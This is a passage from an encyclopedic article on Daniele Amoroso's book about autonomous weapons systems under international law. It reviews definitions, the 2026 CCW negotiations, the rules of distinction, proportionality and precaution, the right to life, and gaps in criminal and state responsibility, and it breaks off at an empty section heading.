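# Daniele Amoroso's Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Law (2020)

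## The book and the weapons it examines

An autonomous weapons system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated by a person, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A few kinds are already in service, notably in missile defence, and armed forces are developing others, including AI-flown fighter aircraft and large swarms of armed drones. No treaty deals specifically with AWS, so whether a state may use one depends on general rules, many of them older than the technology. Governments have argued for more than ten years about whether those rules are enough.

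*Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Law* (2020), by Daniele Amoroso, is a monograph on what the general rules of international law require of these weapons. Amoroso is professor of international law at the University of Cagliari. He also belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want international limits on military robots, so his sympathies in the policy dispute are clear. Nomos in Baden-Baden and Edizioni Scientifiche Italiane in Naples published the study in English as the fourth volume of the series *Cultura giuridica e scambi internazionali*, at a little under 300 pages. As the subtitle, *A Study on Human-Machine Interactions in Ethically and Legally Sensitive Domains*, suggests, Amoroso is more interested in how people and machines share the work of attacking than in the machine alone.

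The book's full text is not openly available, so this account relies on the publisher's summary and table of contents, a published chapter-by-chapter review, and papers that Amoroso has since made freely available, including *The legality of autonomous weapons systems under international humanitarian law* (2025). The later papers are good evidence of what Amoroso thinks but only indirect evidence of what he wrote in 2020.

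### How the argument runs

Amoroso asks whether international law permits the use of AWS, what legal consequences follow when they do harm, and what future rules might look like. The book has five chapters and a short epilogue.

Chapter 1 covers definitions and background. Amoroso starts from US Department of Defense documents on autonomy, under the heading "Taking the Human Out of the Loop", then follows the campaign against AWS into the United Nations and surveys existing systems. In chapter 2 he applies what he calls a legality test, asking whether AWS can respect the right to life and meet the requirements of distinction, proportionality and precaution, which protect civilians in war. His answer depends on the weapon and where it is used. Chapter 3 is about accountability, and in the heading of its conclusion Amoroso refers to the "inevitability" of accountability gaps, cases in which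 a weapon does unlawful harm and no person meets the legal conditions for responsibility. Chapter 4 is about human dignity, human agency and whether it is ever acceptable for a machine to decide to kill. In chapter 5 Amoroso argues that law and morality both require human control, to differing degrees, and sketches the elements of a possible treaty.

The later chapters matter even if engineers solve the problems in chapter 2. Better sensors might one day let a weapon distinguish fighters from civilians, but they would not settle who is responsible for the remaining mistakes or whether human dignity allows people to delegate decisions about using force to a weapon.

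The book draws on four bodies of law. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the laws of war, governs conduct in armed conflict, including whom and what a party may attack. International human rights law sets out what states owe to individuals, and the most important duty for this subject is to respect their right to life. International criminal law makes individuals punishable for war crimes and a few other grave offences. The law of state responsibility determines when a breach of international law is attributed to a state and what that state then owes.

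### What counts as autonomous

International law has no official definition of an AWS, and the British and American definitions differ widely. In its 2011 doctrine on unmanned aircraft, the UK Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and of taking suitable action on that basis. The US Department of Defense's much broader definition, in Directive 3000.09 of 2012, requires no such understanding. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...".

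The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of IHL, uses almost the same functional test, and so does the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban. Amoroso notes in the 2025 chapter that these bodies disagree with the Pentagon on much else. The ICRC still used the test in June 2026, when its paper *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* defined autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention.

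The choice of definition determines whether AWS already exist. The British definition requires a machine to grasp a commander's intent. No existing machine can do this, and nobody can say when one will, so under this definition a debate about the legality of AWS is premature and a ban would prohibit nothing that any army owns. Under the American definition, several armies already own AWS. A House of Lords committee told the British government that its wording was "out of step" with the rest of the world.

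Amoroso favours the functional test. A year after the book, he and a co-author criticised the British definition for more than postponing the whole subject. The Ministry distinguished autonomous weapons from "automated" ones, which follow rules programmed in advance. Machine learning undermines this distinction, because a trained system can respond to its sensors without following rules that anyone wrote, yet it still doesn't understand anyone's intent. The Ministry also held that anyone who knows an automated weapon's rules can predict what it will do. But a weapon's behaviour depends on its surroundings as well as its program, and a city at war can present conditions that no programmer anticipated.

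Amoroso admits that the functional test covers too much. It puts a missile interceptor in the same class as a machine that hunts people through a town, and arguably it also covers landmines. The philosopher Robert Sparrow tried to narrow the class by adding that the system must be complex enough to leave some uncertainty about what it will attack and why, even when it works perfectly. That is closer to what worries people, but governments could argue for years about which sort of complexity counts and how to measure it.

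Amoroso treats the functional test as a necessary but not sufficient condition for the kind of autonomy that deserves legal scrutiny. The test picks out weapons in which a machine has taken over selecting and attacking targets, which the ICRC calls the "critical functions" and which the laws of war assume that people perform. Whether a given weapon is troubling is a separate question for legal analysis. On this view, it is an advantage that the test includes weapons already in service, because lawyers can then study real cases. The test also does not depend on artificial intelligence. In 2025, Amoroso described AI as something that enables autonomy, especially in the more adaptive systems, rather than as part of what autonomy is.

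### Weapons already in service

Iron Dome, an Israeli air defence system, responds automatically to incoming threats. If a human had to examine each interception in detail, the response would often come too late and people on the ground would die. Iron Dome targets objects, and no government has seriously challenged its autonomy in international talks.

Brimstone is a British "fire and forget" missile. In one mode, it identifies its own target after launch by searching for objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.

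The Harpy NG, also Israeli, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then destroys itself in the strike. It can search for enemy radar emissions for up to nine hours and needs no human input after activation. It is simple by the standards of current AI, but it raises harder legal questions than Iron Dome because it detects little apart from a radio signal, and civilians who were absent at launch may be next to the radar at impact. The example counts against any definition that ties legal concern to technical sophistication.

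South Korea's Super aEgis II is a stationary armed sentry for the border with the North. It is the only one of these four weapons that targets people, and it can identify and engage them by itself. According to Amoroso, as far as is known, its operators run it in a semi-autonomous mode in which the machine finds the target and a human decides whether to fire. The functional test still includes it because the test concerns what a weapon is capable of, and a disabled capability can be re-enabled. Italy's official position, set out in a submission to the UN Secretary-General published in 2024, is that an AWS is lawful only if a human keeps the decision whether to apply force to a target already selected. Amoroso points out that a weapon built so that it cannot fire without that decision is no longer autonomous.

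Sources disagree about how far such weapons have spread since then. The ICRC wrote in June 2026 that they were "here – and spreading fast". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike independently have been used in a few conflict zones but are not yet widely deployed. The difference may partly reflect the long-running disagreement over definitions, because a count that includes air defence would be far higher than a count of drones that find their own targets.

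### The talks in Geneva

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013 and did much to put the subject on the diplomatic agenda. The main forum has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. States add to it by protocol, and it has five so far, including one on blinding lasers. The most recent dates from 2003. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed AWS under the convention for about a decade. In 2019 the member states endorsed guiding principles, including one that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force, but they have never agreed on what that requires in practice.

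Pressure for a treaty grew after the book appeared. In 2021 the ICRC proposed that states ban unpredictable AWS and those designed to target people, and restrict the rest. The UN General Assembly took up the subject in 2023, and the Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a binding agreement by 2026. In Geneva the Dutch chair of the GGE circulated a "rolling text", a draft that delegations could amend line by line instead of debating abstract principles.

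All this was supposed to produce results at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. In October seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed twenty-five days of negotiation and a draft protocol within 2027, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower plan ending in 2028. On 29 October a committee of the General Assembly called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, lists the five as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The vote overstates support for a treaty, since the resolution referred only to "an instrument", which may or may not be legally binding. Stop Killer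 Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, according to Edwards (2026) in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.

The CCW's 128 parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night of the conference. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The details deserve some caution because the meeting was closed and Løvold works for Lex International, which favours a treaty. Other reports agree on the result, however. The GGE has a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument,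 and Jurist, a legal news service, reports that states postponed choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is done.

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a release in which the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The mandate sets a drafting task with an end date, which is more than the GGE's earlier discussions had produced. But the states that oppose binding rules have conceded nothing, and they can still veto a protocol in 2028.

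*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that the United States prefers something like guidelines to a treaty, on the ground that international humanitarian law already supplies a framework for the conduct of war, and that Russia, India and Turkey support that view. At the conference, Russia made the same legal argument and raised procedural objections. Jurist cites an earlier Russian paper that asks for a balance between humanitarian concerns and the defence interests of states. The seven-state bloc wanted a binding protocol, and it and the wider majority reply that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. In June the ICRC (2026) had urged governments to use the conference to open negotiations on a binding protocol. Afterwards the ICRC (2026) regretted that they had failed to agree on "a clear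 and immediate negotiation mandate".

Amoroso fits neither camp neatly. In the 2025 chapter he concedes much of the American and Russian premise, accepting that careful interpretation of existing IHL yields a coherent and "reasonably satisfactory" set of obligations. He still wants a treaty, because soldiers need rules they can apply without working through a chain of legal inferences, and because some ethical limits, such as a ban on AWS that target people, go beyond present law. A treaty could also set up bodies to monitor compliance. A government that argues existing law is enough has to accept whatever restrictions that law turns out to impose, including unwelcome ones.

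## Can autonomous weapons obey humanitarian and human rights law?

Existing law restricts an AWS even before it is used in battle. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires each party that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States and Israel are not bound by the Protocol because they have not ratified it, but Amoroso points out in the 2025 chapter that both review new weapons anyway. The GGE repeated the duty almost word for word in its 2019 guiding principles.

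For most weapons, legal review asks only whether the weapon itself belongs to a banned class, such as blinding lasers, or causes unnecessary suffering. A rifle passes even though a soldier could use it to shoot a civilian, because the review doesn't cover the soldier's conduct. But an autonomous weapons system (AWS) selects targets itself, which is the part of the soldier's work that the targeting rules govern. The Swiss delegation argued in Geneva in 2016 that the review must therefore also establish whether, and under what conditions, the weapon can choose its targets lawfully, and Amoroso builds on this argument.

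The words "in some or all circumstances" allow a qualified answer, so a lawyer can approve a weapon for the open sea and reject it for a city. The lawyer also needs to know what the weapon will do. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute concluded that using an AWS would most likely be unlawful if nobody could sufficiently foresee its behaviour and effects. This condition is hard to meet because the surroundings partly trigger an AWS, so the people who launch it may not know exactly what it will hit, or where and when.

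### Distinction

Under the rule of distinction, a party to a conflict may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A related rule protects enemies who are *hors de combat*, meaning they have surrendered or are out of the fight because of wounds, sickness or shipwreck.

Some weapons can already recognise certain military targets. The Harpy NG identifies a radar by its emissions, and Brimstone can pick out a tank. Amoroso notes that existing rules make part of the task easier. Combatants must distinguish themselves from civilians, usually by wearing uniform. Medical aircraft use prescribed light and radio signals, and three orange circles mark installations such as dams. The drafters meant these signs for human eyes, but sensors can detect them too. South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun can reportedly recognise surrender, although it stands in a demilitarised zone with little around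 that could cause errors.

Other protections depend on what people are doing and why. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. A school becomes a military objective if a militia stores its weapons there. A man with a rifle on a roof in a besieged town may be a sniper, or he may be guarding his family's water tank against looters.

Amoroso analyses the difficulty of identifying lawful targets in terms of situation awareness, a term from research on pilots and other operators that means perceiving the elements of a scene, understanding what they mean together and projecting what will happen next. A camera and a classifier can detect a man on a roof with a rifle, but to decide whether he is a lawful target, someone has to work out what he is doing there and what he is about to do.

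In 2025 Amoroso judged that this kind of understanding remained beyond AI and that there was no concrete evidence of an imminent breakthrough. He cited Human Rights Watch and the ICRC, both of which want new limits on these weapons. Such judgements quickly become outdated. In *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* (2017), Amoroso and his regular co-author on the subject, Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science and technology in Naples, quoted a 2011 remark that drones "cannot distinguish a sleeping dog from a bush, even at high noon". That no longer describes machine vision. AI has also improved considerably since 2025, and by late 2026 it is too strong to say flatly that AI cannot understand context. But progress in general-purpose AI is weak evidence about how well a munition could judge the man on the roof through smoke, when he has every reason to deceive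 it. Trials in those conditions would be better evidence, but armed forces keep most such work secret.

Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, defends AWS with an argument that doesn't depend on better technology. He argues that many battlefields contain no civilians, so a weapon can be lawful there without being able to recognise one. An attack on a warship on the high seas is a typical example. Amoroso (2017), in *Jus in bello and jus ad bellum arguments against autonomy*, accepts the point about civilians but replies that the rule on enemies *hors de combat* applies almost everywhere. After the first hit on a warship, for example, some of the crew may be in the water and *hors de combat*.

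Human attackers can't always see a surrender either, and lawyers do not regard high-altitude bombing or attacks beyond visual range as unlawful in themselves. Amoroso grants that this objection has merit, but replies that a court can try a pilot who attacks defenceless people, and that a trial is far harder to arrange when a machine chose the target. That may well be right, but it is an argument about responsibility and does not answer the objection about distinction.

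*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) goes further and argues that critics misunderstand the rule, define AWS too broadly and ignore how armed forces develop and deploy them. The rule's wording gives this criticism some support. It forbids making civilians "the object of attack" and forbids indiscriminate attacks, but it does not require that a weapon never hit a civilian by mistake. The criticism applies more to people who call every AWS unlawful than to Amoroso, who defines AWS broadly but admits that some can distinguish civilians from lawful targets well enough.

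### Proportionality

Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Compliance depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not on how the strike turned out. Amoroso divides the assessment into expected harm, military advantage and excessiveness in both the book and the 2025 chapter.

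Suppose a loitering drone finds a mobile rocket launcher parked thirty metres from a bakery, with people queuing outside. Software can do much of the work of estimating the harm from a strike. The US military already uses programs that calculate blast radius, the spread of fragments and the damage to nearby buildings. Given the length of the queue, such a program might predict four deaths.

The military advantage is harder to compute. Destroying the launcher is worth a great deal if it is the enemy's last and is about to fire on a crowded port, but little if the enemy has forty more or a ceasefire begins at midnight. A machine could take account of some of these facts if someone supplied them, but how much they matter depends on the commander's plans and the phase of the war.

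Someone then has to decide whether four deaths are too many for destroying that launcher, although the two can't be measured in a common unit. Lawyers use the standard of the "reasonable military commander", which allows a range of acceptable answers, so one commander may lawfully fire where another lawfully holds back. A programmer therefore has no single correct answer to encode. According to Amoroso, even advocates of wide use of AWS concede that humans should make this judgement, typically while planning the attack.

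Schmitt suggested that commanders could set an acceptable level of collateral damage in advance for each type of target, such as a tank or a base. Amoroso objected in 2017 that proportionality binds an attacker throughout an attack, not only at the planning stage. A commander might allow up to five deaths in an attack on a launcher that threatens a port, but if the port is empty an hour later, five is far too many. Either a person must correct the figure in real time, which leaves the weapon hardly autonomous, or the weapon must correct it, which requires the judgement that Schmitt's preset figure was meant to make unnecessary. This is why dynamic targeting, in which a weapon attacks targets that emerge during an operation, causes the most trouble. According to the published review, the book singles it out as the hard case but does not conclude that proportionality makes AWS unlawful in themselves.

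One of the supporting examples is weaker. In 2017, Amoroso and Tamburrini imagined a commander who finds a strike proportionate but calls it off, knowing the troops well enough to foresee how killing civilians would affect their morale. They wrote that no foreseeable machine could gauge this. They may be right, but the strike was already lawful. The commander shows good judgement beyond what the proportionality rule requires, and a machine without it might fight less wisely but still comply.

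### Precaution

Article 57 of the Protocol obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and to keep control of the attack, so that they can cancel or suspend it if it would strike civilians or cause excessive harm. Amoroso's most far-reaching conclusion in the 2025 chapter is that these two duties make human oversight a legal obligation when it is practicable and would catch mistakes that the weapon would otherwise make. A commander who leaves it out in those circumstances has not done everything feasible. At a minimum, someone must act as a fail-safe, able to interrupt the weapon before it harms civilians.

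Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, conclude that the fail-safe is needed during a loitering munition's mission as well as at launch, because civilians can enter the area the munition is patrolling. A briefing from the Geneva Academy, a centre for humanitarian and human rights law, similarly concludes that an attack should be limited enough in space and duration for people to recognise changed circumstances and adjust in time.

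The duty extends only to what is feasible, so Amoroso does not ask anyone to examine each of Iron Dome's interceptions. Yet he also writes that some human oversight is necessary whatever the operational scenario. The two statements are compatible for a missile shield, because an operator who has no time to study each rocket can still shut the system down. They are harder to reconcile for a drone that has lost its radio link. Boulanin and colleagues point out that AWS can operate where communications are cut off, which is one of their attractions, and a government could argue that a human veto is not feasible there. The best reply is probably that precaution also governs the choice of weapon, so a commander who has a suitable weapon with a working link should not send one that nobody can recall.

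### If machines become more accurate than soldiers

The argument from precaution assumes that human involvement improves accuracy. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, gave an early reason to doubt that it always does. As Amoroso and Tamburrini recount, he argued at a robot ethics symposium in Sanremo in 2004 that soldiers have a poor record of obeying the laws of war because they are afraid, angry or frustrated and want to stay alive. A robot, he said, has no such emotions, and its designers can program it to hold fire in doubtful cases. Arkin hoped for "ethically restrained" weapons that would follow the rules better than people do. Noel Sharkey, who co-founded the robot arms committee to which Amoroso belongs, replied that foreseeable technology did not support the idea.

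Arkin acknowledged that the machines did not exist. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, quote his warning of "daunting problems", including the discrimination of targets. They infer that in many situations current and foreseeable AWS fall short of a well-trained, conscientious soldier. This is a higher standard than Arkin's, since real armies also contain badly trained and frightened soldiers.

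Amoroso and Tamburrini's better reply accepts that machines may one day surpass soldiers on average, but holds that they would still make different mistakes from people. Researchers have deliberately fooled image-recognition systems into mistaking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that any human observer would spot. Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute these errors to a "semantic gap", meaning that the machine does not perceive the world as people do. In the 2025 chapter, Amoroso describes AI as finding statistical correlations in data without understanding what the data mean. That description may not fit every newer system, but the legal argument depends only on the errors being different.

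Suppose, for illustration, that a machine mistakes 2 in every 100 civilian vehicles for military ones, and a person mistakes 5. If both must agree before an attack, and their errors are unrelated, they will wrongly attack only about 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 (0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001), one-twentieth of the machine's error rate on its own. The benefit shrinks if the same decoy fools both, and it disappears if the person approves whatever the machine proposes or has no time to object. Greater machine accuracy therefore does not by itself defeat the argument for human involvement. The argument fails when people can no longer catch the machine's remaining mistakes, and the duty of precaution could then count against human involvement if people introduced more errors than they removed.

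In 2017 Amoroso discussed an "IHL Turing test" proposed by the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman. A weapon would pass if an observer could not tell it from a human by its compliance with IHL alone. Amoroso agreed that a machine might pass one day, but only in the very distant future, barring an unforeseen leap. AI has progressed rapidly in the nine years since, so his forecast of when a machine might pass deserves less confidence than his view that one might.

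How much the forecast matters depends on how IHL is read. Boulanin and colleagues describe two readings. On the first, IHL regulates only effects, and armed forces may combine people and machines as they like provided the results are lawful. The second also requires human beings to make certain evaluations themselves. The argument from precaution works even on the first reading, which makes it useful against sceptical governments, but better technology could weaken it. In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), Yuval Shany, a former member of the UN Human Rights Committee, avoids this problem by opposing AWS even if they follow the rules on the conduct of hostilities better than people do. His argument starts from a human capacity that matters apart from compliance, so it has to persuade people who care mainly about results. Amoroso relies on both kinds of argument, and turns to human dignity and agency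 later in the book.

### The right to life

The discussion so far assumes a war, but human rights law also applies in peacetime. Human Rights Watch, a leading member of the campaign for a ban, expects police forces to use AWS. IHL permits attacks on combatants because they are combatants, and allows some civilian deaths as collateral damage. Human rights law does neither, as Amoroso and Tamburrini explained in 2017. It allows killing only as an exception that the state must justify under strict conditions, and its "proportionality" test is much stricter than the IHL test of the same name.

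Amoroso examines distinction, proportionality and precaution under human rights law as well as international humanitarian law. According to the published review, he considers the right to life in two settings, friendly fire and riot control.

The wartime rules leave a gap when it comes to friendly fire. The principle of distinction protects civilians and enemies who are out of the fight, but it offers little to a state's own soldiers, who are combatants, if their side's weapon mistakes their vehicle for an enemy one. Those soldiers still have a right to life that their state must respect. Releasing an AWS in a desert with no civilians may therefore comply with the rules that protect civilians but still be dangerous if friendly troops are crossing it. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *Filling the Empty Box*, accordingly list friendly forces beside civilians among the features of a setting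 that should affect how much human control a weapon needs.

The stricter standard changes the result more in riot control. In war, a weapon can sometimes comply by recognising a category of object, such as a radar or a tank, but a crowd contains no category of people whom the police may kill on sight. A man about to throw a petrol bomb may pose a threat to life, then stop posing one seconds later if he drops it and runs. An officer has to judge the danger from each person and whether a warning or less force would end it. Machines are worst at these judgements, which riot control constantly requires, and the object recognition they do best is of little use. Border sentries raise the same problem outside wartime. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which in 2015 called for meaningful human control over any machine autonomy in selecting human targets.

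Diplomats have paid little attention to human rights law in this area. In a 2017 article, Amoroso predicted that it would remain marginal in the Geneva discussions, as it had been in earlier meetings there, and he largely left it out of the article for the same reason.

### When their use is lawful

Amoroso ends the second chapter of the book by asking whether autonomy in weapons systems has "passed the test". His answer is that it passes only in some conditions, and that the kind and degree of human involvement required vary with the weapon and its surroundings. The 2025 chapter spells out what Amoroso thinks IHL demands with present technology:

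- In cities and other places where civilians and military targets are close together, a human commander must make the critical decisions at the planning stage and remain responsible for them.
- An AWS may pursue targets that emerge during an operation only in settings such as deserts or the sea, where the attacker can reasonably ensure that civilians are absent or where they are clearly separate from the targets.
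- In every setting, a human must be able to stop the weapon, with the training and the interface to do so effectively.

Whether the Harpy NG could meet these conditions depends on how and where it is used. It could meet them if it were sent against a warship's radar far from civilian shipping and an operator could call it off. Over a town it would fail, because an enemy can drive a mobile radar up to a hospital after launch. The conditions concern civilians, so even at sea they do not address enemies who surrender or can no longer fight. In 2017 Amoroso thought lethal uses were problematic everywhere because of such enemies. A human able to stop the attack reduces that problem only if they can see these people in time.

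The published review describes the scenarios in the book's test as rather abstract, and possibly too simple for some readers given how complex the subject is, but valuable as an initial orientation. That seems fair, since a category such as "urban" or "desert" gives a military lawyer a place to begin, but real operations cross from one category into another.

The same reviewer wanted more on non-international armed conflicts, meaning civil wars and other wars against armed groups, and this is the more serious omission. The 1977 Protocol that supplies most of the rules above deals with international conflicts. Customary law extends distinction, proportionality and precaution to non-international ones, but the facts there are usually harder to judge. Fighters often wear no uniform and live among civilians, so many targeting decisions depend on whether someone is taking a direct part in hostilities,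 the judgement for which Amoroso thinks machines are least reliable. In such wars, his conditions would allow AWS to pursue emerging targets only in unpopulated areas. A government fighting rebels at home may also police a street in the morning and fight a battle there in the afternoon, so its weapon would have to meet two very different standards for killing on the same day.

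## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon breaks the law?

Suppose an army launches a loitering weapon at an enemy radar on an empty hillside. Like the Harpy NG, the weapon homes in on radar signals. The army's model has no radio link, so no one can call it off. While it circles, the enemy tows the radar into a village and parks it against a school wall. The weapon dives at the radar and kills eleven pupils. The enemy probably broke the law by parking there, but the attacker still has its own duties towards civilians.

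According to the published review, Amoroso argues that it is hard to hold anyone responsible for such harm because the machines are unpredictable and many people design, develop, buy and deploy them. The unpredictability in the school case is simple, since the captain who launched the weapon knew that it would dive at a radar but not where the radar would be. Machine learning can make the problem worse, because engineers may see a trained system's inputs and outputs without understanding what happens in between.

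The number of people involved creates what philosophers call the problem of many hands. Amoroso and Tamburrini illustrated it in their 2017 article with a drone that, in tests, mistakes certain civilian buildings for military ones 5 per cent of the time. The manufacturer, eager to sell, reports 0.5 per cent. The secretary of defence sends the drone to the troops and advises great caution near civilian objects, but doesn't mention a failure rate. A commander interprets this advice loosely and sends the drone over a sparsely populated area, where it bombs a hospital. They all behaved badly, and so did the programmer who released the software, but Amoroso and Tamburrini think it would be unfair to charge any one of them with a war crime.

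### Criminal law

The captain's order helped to cause the eleven deaths, but to convict, a criminal court must also find intent, knowledge or recklessness, which is hard when a machine has done something nobody expected (Justice in Conflict, *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, 2025).

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals under its founding treaty, the Rome Statute. Charges against the captain for what happened at the school would fail under both of the war crimes in the Statute that might seem to apply. One is intentionally directing an attack against civilians, but the captain directed this attack at a radar. The other is launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm, but the captain believed that the hillside was empty.

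In a slightly different case, the captain knows that this enemy tends to hide its radars in villages, thinks it may well happen again and launches anyway. Lawyers call this *dolus eventualis*, which means foreseeing that a crime may result and accepting the risk. Recklessness, the nearest idea in English-speaking legal systems, means consciously taking an unjustified risk. People who use AWS are much more likely to take such a risk than to want to kill civilians, so it matters a great deal whether taking it is enough for a conviction.

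At the ICC, accepting a known risk (*dolus eventualis*) is not enough for a conviction. The Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless it provides otherwise, and a person who does not mean to bring about a result must at least know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The Court's judges accepted *dolus eventualis* at an early stage in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, but later changed course, and the 2014 appeal judgment in the same case excludes it. Amoroso agrees with the Court, according to the published review. The Statute's wording supports this position, since a captain who thinks that the radar might end up beside a school does not know that it will. In 2017 Amoroso and Tamburrini had already observed that the Statute omits recklessness, and that its status in customary law is controversial.

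The reviewer found Amoroso's reasoning convincing but wanted more on the wider dispute. That request is fair, because the size of the accountability gap depends largely on the dispute. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, treats recklessness as sufficient in some cases under customary law. A court that took this view could convict the captain who gambled, and might also convict the manufacturer who concealed a 5 per cent failure rate. Both would escape conviction on the ICC's reading, but so would a gunner who took the same gamble with an ordinary shell.

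Prosecutors could look beyond the captain. The software developer would be hard to convict, because prosecutors would have to prove that the developer deliberately made the program defective to bring about a crime, and the weapon that hit the school worked exactly as its developer intended. Amoroso also considers joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used to hold people who shared a criminal plan responsible for crimes that other members carried out. It looks better suited to cases involving many people, but it would be of little use for the hospital strike, because the people behind it shared no criminal plan and knew too little about what the others had done. The ICC has also not adopted the doctrine.

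Superior responsibility is easier to prove in one respect, because negligence can be enough. A military commander answers for crimes by subordinates that he knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. But a weapon is not a subordinate, and nobody can punish it. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that the doctrine requires effective control, which a commander hardly has over a machine that acts without supervision and faster than people can react. The captain is a subordinate, but the colonel is not liable under this doctrine if the captain committed no crime.

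Some writers still hope this doctrine can be used. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), calls it a key mechanism and would hold commanders liable for deploying a system with serious and foreseeable defects. But Mako also writes that the doctrine was made for human hierarchies and fails when applied to AWS. Treating a weapon as a subordinate would change the present law. According to Heller, nearly all scholars on both sides of the debate accept that the doctrine does not allow this.

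### State responsibility

The parents of the eleven pupils may have a better chance against the state, because the law of state responsibility does not require a guilty individual. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules in 2001. A state is responsible if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is easy in the school case because the captain belongs to the armed forces, which are an organ of the state. The captain's conduct therefore counts as the state's own, even if it went beyond orders. The general rules also contain no requirement of intent or negligence, and various authors have concluded that AWS pose no problem for state responsibility.

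Amoroso thinks this conclusion is premature. The Commission's articles are only "secondary" rules, while "primary" rules, such as distinction and proportionality, determine what a state must not do. A primary rule may contain a mental element of its own. If it does, and nobody had the required state of mind, the state has not broken the rule and there is nothing to attribute. In the school example, the attack may not have violated distinction, because nobody on the attacking side made civilians the object of attack. It may not have violated proportionality either, because the captain expected no civilian harm.

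Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, reads the law in a very similar way but draws the opposite lesson. She finds modest support for the view that the rule of distinction includes a mental element. In 2005, for instance, a claims commission for Eritrea and Ethiopia accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property but saw no evidence of an intention to target civilians. Israel, New Zealand and the United States also officially read intent into the rule. Pacholska therefore argues that a state commits no breach when its forces attack civilians through an honest and reasonable mistake, provided they took every feasible precaution. This gap comes from humanitarian law and would exist without military AI. She concludes that military AI raises no unique issue for state responsibility.

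Pacholska tests this with a case in which villagers carrying machetes for protection flee an attack at night and run towards a foreign army's base. The base's defence system flags them as a threat. In one version, human sentries wrongly confirm that the group is hostile and a commander authorises fire. If they could feasibly have done nothing more to verify the target, the state has broken no law. In the other version, a fully autonomous system opens fire without confirmation. The state is responsible because its commander fielded a weapon that attacked before anyone had done everything feasible to verify the target. On this analysis, taking people out of the decision can make it easier to hold the state responsible.

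The parents' best argument follows from the same reasoning. If the duty of precaution covers the choice of weapon, the captain may have breached it by choosing one that nobody could recall when the enemy could move the target. A tribunal could find a breach without finding that anyone wished or expected to hurt a child. Amoroso's warning therefore applies more strongly to distinction and proportionality than to precaution, which he reads broadly. The state might still escape responsibility if it had no recallable weapon available, or if the fault was mechanical. Pacholska notes that a simple malfunction usually counts as *force majeure*, an event beyond the state's control that excuses the breach.

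Pacholska admits that basing every claim on the commander's conduct can be unfair to the commander, particularly when a complex weapon has passed legal review and then fails in conditions like those of its tests. For future systems that can change their own rules of operation, she suggests treating the weapon as an agent of the state, so that its conduct would count directly as the state's, though no one has yet used the law in this way.

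Lutiana Barbosa doubts that small adjustments will be enough. Her doctoral thesis, *Autonomous weapons systems and the international responsability of states*, which Amoroso co-supervised, identifies thirteen issues of concern that extend well beyond attribution, and concludes that the current regime is insufficient. One issue is assurances of non-repetition, the promises that a state may owe after a breach. A state would struggle to give one about a weapon whose behaviour it cannot fully predict. Barbosa's main proposals are new attribution rules and strict liability, under which a state would pay without proof of fault. Her book based on the thesis devotes a part of its reform programme to each. Strict liability would cover cases where someone was wrong to deploy the weapon, as Pacholska's approach does, but also the case in which everyone acted properly and the pupils still died.

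### Compensation and punishment

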